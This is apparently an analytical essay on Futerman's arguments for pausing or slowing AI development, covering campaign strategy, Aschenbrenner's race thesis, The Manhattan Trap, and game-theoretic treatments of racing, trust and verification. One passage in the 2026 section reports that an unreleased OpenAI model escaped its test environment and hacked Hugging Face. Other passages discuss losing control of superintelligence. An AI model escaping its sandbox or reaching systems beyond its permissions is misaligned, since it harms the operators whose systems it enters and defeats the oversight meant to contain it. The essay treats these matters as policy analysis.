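His argument about values is stronger. A civilisation that advances slowly for five hundred years and can still change course has not lost its potential, and nobody knows which technologies require superintelligence. The disagreement also matters less today than it might seem, since both would welcome a ban lasting decades. They would differ over whether a treaty should say when the ban ends.

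### Could one country start it?

In a 2024 forum thread about why people so rarely discussed a global pause, someone wrote that nobody was really suggesting a unilateral pause would be effective. Futerman disagreed. He thought a pause by one major player, such as the United States, China, Britain or the EU, could be pretty effective with the right messaging, and that an American pause in particular might start a chain reaction, though he didn't say how.

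Another forum commenter described some ways it could happen. The rival might feel less rushed and pause too, or it might slow down because it had depended on copying the leader's models and smuggling its chips. Even if the rival carried on and took a commanding lead, it would have more time to be careful. That last case is not very reassuring, because the rival may not use the time that way.

The history of genetically modified (GM) crops offers some evidence. In *Go Mobilize*, a 2023 case study based on 70 to 80 hours of research and a survey of six historians, Charlie Harrison traced how European protesters won a halt. Opposition rose quickly after 1996, from 46% to 65% in France and from 33% to 51% in Britain. Mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep contributed to the rise, though neither had much to do with GM food. Several governments banned crops that the EU had approved,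 supermarkets removed GM ingredients, and in 1999 five countries refused to approve anything new. By 2018 farmers grew less than 0.1 million hectares of GM crops in Europe, compared with more than 70 million in the United States.

The European halt, often called a de facto moratorium, counts as slowing in Futerman's terms because it covered one region and depended on ordinary regulators. It spread from country to country within Europe because governments there shared a market and a system for approving crops. A few stubborn governments could block approval for everybody, and companies preferred one strict set of rules to a patchwork. The United States was not part of that system and kept planting. The case is therefore evidence that a halt can spread among countries that already make rules together, which the United States and China do not.

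Harrison also doubted the alliance between the safety and ethics camps that Futerman had proposed earlier that year. He pointed out that stopping the largest models would not stop facial recognition or autonomous weapons. He also noted that the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased software, had called existential risk "corporate-funded junk science". He thought artists would be easier to recruit because they had their own dispute with the companies over jobs and copyright.

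### How openly should campaigners oppose AI?

Clare (2023), in *Pausing AI might be good policy, but it's bad politics*, advised campaigners to learn from people who block new housing. They ask for homes that are affordable, attractive and harmless to wildlife, and rarely say that they oppose housing. If no developer can meet their demands, nobody builds. Clare suggested asking AI companies for independent audits, ethics reviews, public reports on risk and compensation for workers who lose their jobs to automation. Companies would also have to show that unusually large and capable models were safe before releasing them.

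Futerman replied in the comments that successful campaigns against earlier technologies had opposed them openly. He cited precedents from his essay, such as solar geoengineering, where the Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people in northern Europe, had called on Harvard to shut down a planned experiment. He concluded that softening the message was "not necessarily" a good idea. He liked Harrison's advice to stress injustice, and also suggested saying, as his essay had, that the companies are building something dangerous. But he agreed with Clare that the movement needed concrete demands, more allies and more varied tactics, and that "pause" might not be the best slogan.

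His examples show that blunt opposition can succeed, but he chose them because they succeeded. To compare the two approaches, he would also need to count the blunt campaigns that failed and the campaigns that won without admitting what they opposed, as Clare's housing campaigners did. Another commenter on Clare's essay posted survey estimates suggesting that both messages can win public support. About 51% of Americans supported a pause on AI research and 25% opposed it, while 70% wanted regulation like that of the Food and Drug Administration and 21% did not. Clare's proposal is a way of slowing AI by the definitions Futerman set out a year later, so the two disagreed more about presentation than policy.

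### Would a pause backfire?

A third comment criticised an essay from the forum's AI Pause Debate Week in September 2023, almost certainly the one whose author argued that a pause would probably backfire. The author thought that safety research improves by testing ideas on real systems, so a pause would limit researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4. The author considered such models already fairly well aligned, because developers can inspect and adjust every part of a neural network, which nobody can do with a brain.

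The essay also described a hardware overhang. If governments pause training but the computing power a given sum buys keeps doubling every two and a half years, that sum will buy sixteen times as much after ten years. AI ability could then jump suddenly when the pause is lifted, which the author considered the most dangerous way for AI to develop. During the pause, research would move to secret laboratories and to countries with looser rules, and countries inside the pause might be tempted to go to war with those outside it. A global pause might avoid some of this, but the author thought it was unlikely and would bring a serious risk of permanent tyranny.

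Futerman objected that these predictions assume different political conditions. If governments leave chips alone and allow companies to relocate, they must see AI as important but not exceptional, somewhat like climate change. If they are ready to fight over breaches of the pause, they must see it as more like nuclear weapons. One government is unlikely to hold both views. He anticipated the reply that countries might differ, and answered that ideas spread between them and that a powerful state would try economic and diplomatic pressure long before war. If the United States or China treated the pause as vital to its security, smaller countries under its influence wouldn't dare to host the work.

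This is a good objection to the claim that all the consequences are likely to occur together, although the author had admitted that parts of the picture were probably wrong. It is less convincing if attitudes change over time, since a government might begin with a mild pause that ignores chips and become much more alarmed as a rival catches up. Futerman's comment also doesn't answer the arguments about safety research and overhang, which don't depend on any particular view of international politics. *Deconfusing Pauses* partly answers the overhang argument. Overhang is mostly a problem when a hard stop ends suddenly, and slowing can use gentler measures that never have to end all at once.

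### The proposals of 2026

In 2023 Harrison thought campaigners had neither political allies nor a shocking event that would turn the public against AI. Both had begun to appear by summer 2026. Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates* described an unreleased OpenAI model that reportedly escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called such behaviour a "warning shot" and asked the companies to pace development together.

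The companies' own staff had already asked for something similar. On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", according to Fortune (2026), which lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research, but didn't call for a stop or a pause. In Futerman's terms this is preparation for slowing, and the signatories wrote of "the option to buy time". But tools for checking what other countries' developers are doing would be just as useful for a moratorium.

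Amodei went further on 12 September, when he said that the industry must "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", as quoted in *Hey Dario* (2026), a hostile Washington Free Beacon editorial. He said that safety measures needed time to catch up, according to ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026). This is also a slowdown rather than a pause, since he expects development to continue.

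The industry disagrees with Futerman about whether anyone can begin alone. The July signatories wrote that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a consensus that no single lab could realistically slow down by itself. That is probably right about companies, because customers and investors can quickly move to a competitor. It applies less to the United States, which could bind all of its companies at once. Those companies would then risk losing ground only to foreign competitors, and the size of that risk would depend on whether those competitors slowed down too.

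Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill for a moratorium on building data centres. Futerman would class it as slowing, even though it is called a moratorium, because it is a national measure aimed at the way people build AI today. Leicht argues in *Press Play To Continue* that its supporters have misjudged the politics, even if they are right about the risks.

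Proposals to prohibit superintelligence come much closer to a moratorium. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence would lift its ban only once there is public support and scientific consensus that superintelligence can be developed safely, so the ban could end after a few years or last indefinitely. The statement is only a few sentences long and doesn't provide for the inspectors and enforcement that Futerman thinks a moratorium needs, but researchers have since drafted a full international agreement. It would also hold back superintelligence only until people could develop it safely. The researchers concede that the agreement would sacrifice some benefits of AI, give up America's lead, risk leaking secrets during inspections and create some openings for authoritarian rule, though they think the current race creates more of these openings.

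## Why does he reject a national race to superintelligence?

The lasting ban Futerman has in mind could hardly survive a race between the United States and China. On 4 June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had been on the OpenAI team studying how to control superhuman AI, published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length argument that America should run and win this race. Futerman answered on 15 July with *Against Aschenbrenner* (2024). By December he and Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis had written a paper on the same subject, *The Manhattan Trap*.

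### Aschenbrenner's case

Aschenbrenner thinks AGI could arrive by 2027. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, thought the assumptions behind this forecast needed more scrutiny. In Aschenbrenner's view, AI systems would then speed up AI research until they reached superintelligence, and the first country to control a superintelligence would have a decisive military advantage, perhaps even over rivals with nuclear weapons. He fears that a dictatorship with that advantage could last indefinitely. According to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a commentary on his essay, he expects the US government to absorb the leading AI companies into a national project by 2027 or 2028. He trusts American checks and balances to contain the project because they have held for more than 200 years.

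He also argues for speed on safety grounds. A country with a lead of a year or two could spend six months of it making sure its systems were under control, which would be impossible with a lead of only two months. He calls a safety treaty "fanciful" because in a close race either side could break out of the agreement and reach superintelligence first, and each would fear that the other was about to. He therefore wants America to build up its lead and then negotiate safety rules from a position of strength.

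### Whose survival is at stake?

Futerman's objection comes from securitisation theory, which the political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in a 1998 book. The theory describes how an issue becomes a matter of security. Somebody with authority declares that it threatens the survival of something people value, usually their state, and if the audience accepts this, measures that would normally be outrageous become legitimate. Futerman gives the example of a coal plant near a border that kills ten people a year in the neighbouring country. Nobody would expect the neighbour to bomb the plant, but if a missile from the same country killed five people, the neighbour might consider bombing the launch site, even though the missile killed fewer people.

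It also matters whose survival people are trying to protect. National securitisation protects one state and tends to lead to military competition and deterrence, while humanity macrosecuritisation protects everyone and tends to lead to mutual restraint. In a 2023 doctoral thesis, Nathan Sears examined ten attempts to treat something as a threat to all humanity, including nuclear weapons, the ozone hole, climate change and AI. He concluded that the attempts failed when the great powers could not agree that the common danger came before their rivalry. A few at least partly succeeded, including those on the ozone hole and biological weapons.

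One of the failures was the Baruch Plan of 1946. Some of the scientists behind the atomic bomb had argued that it endangered everybody and that no country should control it alone. In the plan, the United States proposed an international authority to run the dangerous parts of atomic energy, but it wanted to keep its own bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted those bombs destroyed first and would not stop building its own while America had a monopoly. Each government feared the other more than the bomb, and the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. Futerman still finds some encouragement in the plan because drafting and negotiating it took only about a year. An agreement on superintelligence also wouldn't require either side to surrender one, since nobody has built one yet.

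The history fits Sears's description, but it is weaker evidence about cause. The Soviet Union was already working on a bomb when the negotiations began, and two governments that distrust each other will both talk about national security and refuse to disarm, so the talk may be a result of the rivalry. Charlie Harrison, who had studied the protests against modified crops, raised a similar doubt in the comments, suggesting that military and economic incentives could do as much as rhetoric to turn AI into a security issue. Ten cases, one of them AI, are too few to separate the two explanations.

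### A prophecy that could fulfil itself

Futerman mainly accuses Aschenbrenner of helping to create the race he claimed to predict. He counted 31 mentions of "national security" in *Situational Awareness* and six of "humanity". Of the essay's seven uses of "existential", only one clearly meant the danger that AGI poses to humanity, while three referred to a race with China. Aschenbrenner also described superintelligence as a national security issue and wrote that "the United States must win", which is better evidence than the word counts, since they prove little about an essay aimed partly at Washington.

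The charge rests partly on how much AGI would cost. Aschenbrenner expected it to be enormously expensive, and Futerman replied that governments spend that much only on what they believe they need to survive. Unless someone persuaded them that they needed superintelligence to survive, AGI might take much longer, and they would lose little by pausing because they would only be giving up a huge expense. Once one government was persuaded, its rivals would have reason to follow. Futerman also doubted that America would ever give up any of its lead for the sake of safety. The Manhattan Project carried on after the German bomb project had failed, and during the Cold War American officials worried about a "missile gap" that did not exist.

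The argument about money has become less convincing over time. In their 2025 AI Frontiers article, Katzke and Futerman themselves noted that investors in Stargate, a private data-centre venture, had promised between $100 billion and $500 billion. The Manhattan Project cost about $30 billion in today's money. Companies can evidently raise enough without a government project, although government backing might still speed them up.

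The argument about rivals has held up better. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence but might feel compelled to if Americans keep insisting that it is. They add that the US government has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has let Nvidia sell some powerful chips to China.

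### Replies from the forum

Stephen Clare, who had earlier advised pause campaigners to soften their message, made the most substantial objections. He thought Futerman had treated a question about incentives as a choice between narratives. He argued that if cheating on a treaty would bring permanent dominance, governments may cheat whatever story they tell about humanity. He pointed out that Aschenbrenner had discussed treaties and rejected them as unstable. Clare also thought Futerman had misread Aschenbrenner as wanting American values to win. Aschenbrenner had written that he believes in freedom and democracy because he does not know what the right values are, and he hoped that a free society would let very different values flourish.

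Futerman conceded that he had missed the paragraph on treaties. He later called instability "the strongest argument" against his hope that a shared sense of danger would lead to an agreement to stop AGI. But he thought many readers were wrong to conclude that America should race just because an agreement would be unstable. They would first have to rule out other options, such as ordinary regulation, technical standards, or a shared sense of danger without a formal treaty. He is right, but these options are much weaker than the ban he prefers.

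On the misreading, Futerman answered that Aschenbrenner's motives made no difference, because a national race would have the same effects whether it was run for all humanity or for America. That is a fair answer about the race itself, but Clare's point also concerned what happens afterwards. On that, Futerman relied on his doubt that the US security establishment would protect a plural society, though he still guessed that it would be better for free countries to have more power than China.

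Clare then argued that even if securitisation is dangerous, Futerman had to show that it is more dangerous than pursuing cooperation that might fail, which could spread the technology or entrench authoritarian rule. Futerman agreed that somebody had to show this, but thought Sears's cases partly did so. He added that a race might bring totalitarianism too. Seth Herd, another commenter, agreed that Aschenbrenner had not considered the alternatives properly, but said that this did not make them better. Herd still leaned towards Aschenbrenner's strategy, though he called himself highly uncertain. His view seems reasonable, because Futerman had shown that the race was not inevitable but had not shown that avoiding it was safer.

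When a commenter called OscarD listed better cybersecurity at AI companies as something everyone could support, Futerman replied that he was unsure, because a country that expects rivals to steal its models has less reason to race. He even thought it might be good for America to share its models with China directly. In the essay, he had accepted that stronger security could be useful, as long as governments treated it as ordinary policy.

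### The Manhattan Trap

In the comments, Futerman had mentioned that he was working on a fuller case for international control. In *The Manhattan Trap*, which went online in January 2025, he and Katzke make that case by appealing to governments' self-interest, no longer asking them to put humanity first. They accept two assumptions behind the argument for racing and try to show that a selfish state that believed them would not want to race.

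One assumption is that superintelligence (ASI) would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. ASI's abilities would have to grow too suddenly for rivals to keep up, and it would have to defeat nuclear deterrence. The other assumption is that states are rational, understand what ASI would mean, and care above all about their own survival. Three dangers follow from these assumptions.

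He thinks a race could start a war. Nuclear states are safe from one another because each could retaliate after an attack. If an American ASI would remove China's ability to retaliate, China has reason to strike first, perhaps with cyberattacks or a limited strike on data centres. America could avoid this if China did not understand ASI, but then there would be no race to win. America could also try to hide the project, but data centres on that scale are hard to hide. Or China might hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that America would have no lead that would let it slow down for safety.

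**Loss of control.** A system that could defeat every army would threaten its own makers if they lost control of it. The sudden growth in ability that made it this powerful would also leave them very little time to learn to control it, and competition would tempt them to skip that work.

**A race could damage democracy.** Whoever controlled the ASI would have the same advantage over Congress, the courts and the police as over foreign armies. No American institution has ever had to check anything so powerful, so the 200 years of checks and balances that Aschenbrenner cites offer little reassurance.

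A country would have to get past all three dangers to win. Suppose, for illustration, that it had an 80% chance of getting past each one. Its chance of getting past all three would then be only about 50%.

Rendall and colleagues later cited Katzke and Futerman on the danger of war, but they doubt that leaders would attack a nuclear power over a technology that many of them regard as science fiction. They think an attack becomes more plausible if one side's AI is visibly and rapidly improving itself. Their doubt also counts against the assumption that states are well informed. Leaders who do not understand ASI are less likely to start a war over it, but also less likely to see why they should hold back.

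Sarah Kreps goes further in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), arguing that faster AGI development could make relations between rival powers more stable. In the same collection, James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligence. If Fearon is right, winning the race would not give a country a decisive advantage, which removes much of the reason to race.

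### A prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma?

People who think the race is inevitable usually have a prisoner's dilemma in mind. In that game each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race even though both would prefer that neither did. Katzke and Futerman argue that ASI is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does, and races only because it fears the other will. The following scores are invented to illustrate this, and show how well one country does:

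| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 4 | 1 |
| **Race** | 3 | 2 |

Let *p* be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*. Holding back is therefore better whenever *p* is above one half. If the country thinks its rival is 70% likely to hold back, holding back is worth 3.1 and racing 2.7. At 30%, holding back is worth 1.9 and racing 2.3, so the country should race.

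Swapping the 4 and the 3 makes racing alone better than mutual restraint. Racing then comes out one point ahead at every value of *p*, so no amount of trust can make restraint the better choice. The argument therefore depends on whether leaders prefer mutual restraint to being the only side to build ASI.

Katzke and Futerman's case for this is weaker than their three dangers suggest, because some of those dangers come from competition. A country racing alone would be under less pressure to neglect safety, as Aschenbrenner argues about a healthy lead. It would still face a possible attack, a technology that might improve too fast to control, and the threat to its own democracy. Those dangers may be enough, but only if leaders fear them more than they want permanent military dominance.

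Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reach a similar conclusion more cautiously. They start from a prisoner's dilemma and lower the score for racing alone until it equals the score for mutual restraint, because a decisive advantage might require an enormous lead that rivals could erase by stealing models. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But in their table racing is still better if the rival races and no worse if it doesn't, so a country with any doubt that its rival will hold back would do better to race. To make restraint the better choice even when the rival holds back, they need the extra benefits of cooperation, or penalties for racing, which they discuss later.

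Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate when each game applies. In their model, a country that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its ASI, and one that pauses has none. They score a safe win as 1 and calculate how large the loss from losing control must be, on the same scale, for a pause to be worthwhile. For two evenly matched countries in a winner-takes-all contest, with little uncertainty about the technology, both race if that loss is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and about 8.9 they are in a trust dilemma, and above 8.9 each would pause even if the other raced. If leaders put the chance of losing control at 5%, the 1.6 threshold rises to about 2.9.

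Human extinction is surely worse than 1.6 on this scale, so the model supports Katzke and Futerman if leaders take the danger seriously. Roussel and colleagues think concern is growing, but their evidence is mostly expert statements, opinion polls and the safety summits of 2023 and 2024. None of it shows that American or Chinese leaders would give up an advantage. They also find that a country that is behind needs more persuading, because cutting corners on safety may be its only way to catch up.

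### How much checking would be enough?

Verification is very important in a trust dilemma because each side needs some assurance that the other is holding back. Inspections often fail because they reveal too much about a country's other weapons. Katzke and Futerman think arms control would be easier for ASI because a project would need giant data centres that satellites can see, and because nobody uses ASI yet, so banning it would not disrupt an economy or an army. They accept that arms control for AI in general would probably fail.

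The line between the two is harder to draw than they suggest. Rendall and colleagues note that AI coding agents already do important work in building AI, so a product sold to programmers may also be a step towards superintelligence. A treaty would have to separate forbidden research from ordinary commercial research even though both use the same chips. Katzke and Futerman admit that better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, would make control more difficult.

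They also claim that the worse a race would be compared with mutual restraint, the less reliable the checks need to be. Their own example supports this. A country scores 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 if both race and 0 for holding back alone, so it needs to be only about 11% confident that its rival will hold back. But the claim is not true in general. Extreme danger makes weak checks acceptable only if the country would add a good deal to the danger by joining the race. Subtracting ten from both scores in the right-hand column of the table above, as if any race by the rival would be a disaster for everyone, makes the race far worse. The country still needs to be more than 50% confident, because joining the race is still one point better than staying out.

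Katzke and Futerman thought that strong enforcement would probably be unnecessary, because rational states would not want to cheat and the fear of war would deter them anyway. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum disagree, and think penalties would have to be very strong and might have to apply even to quite small violations. Futerman himself had said that a moratorium could require threats of force. Katzke and Futerman's view works only if every government sees the situation as a trust dilemma, because a government that secretly sees it as a prisoner's dilemma will sign the treaty and cheat.

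### What they asked Washington to do

In their AI Frontiers article *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), Katzke and Futerman made proposals based on the paper. The United States and China would begin with talks between officials and technical experts to agree on what makes ASI dangerous and how to check for it. Intelligence agencies would monitor energy use and construction, outside auditors would examine how developers use their computing power, and mechanisms built into chips would help verify compliance. The two countries could later lead a wider system with a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. As a first step, President Trump would "force China to the negotiating table" by opposing any attempt to build ASI, at home or abroad.

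The title is striking from someone who had criticised Aschenbrenner for putting national security first. Futerman can defend it because he had made an exception for cases where people see AGI itself as the threat, and here the enemy is the technology. Appealing to self-interest is also more likely to move a government than appealing to humanity. But the article gives readers worried about China a reason to demand that China stop, and only its argument about trust explains why America must stop as well. Trump has so far preferred to compete. Rendall and colleagues quote him in 2026 as proclaiming "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"
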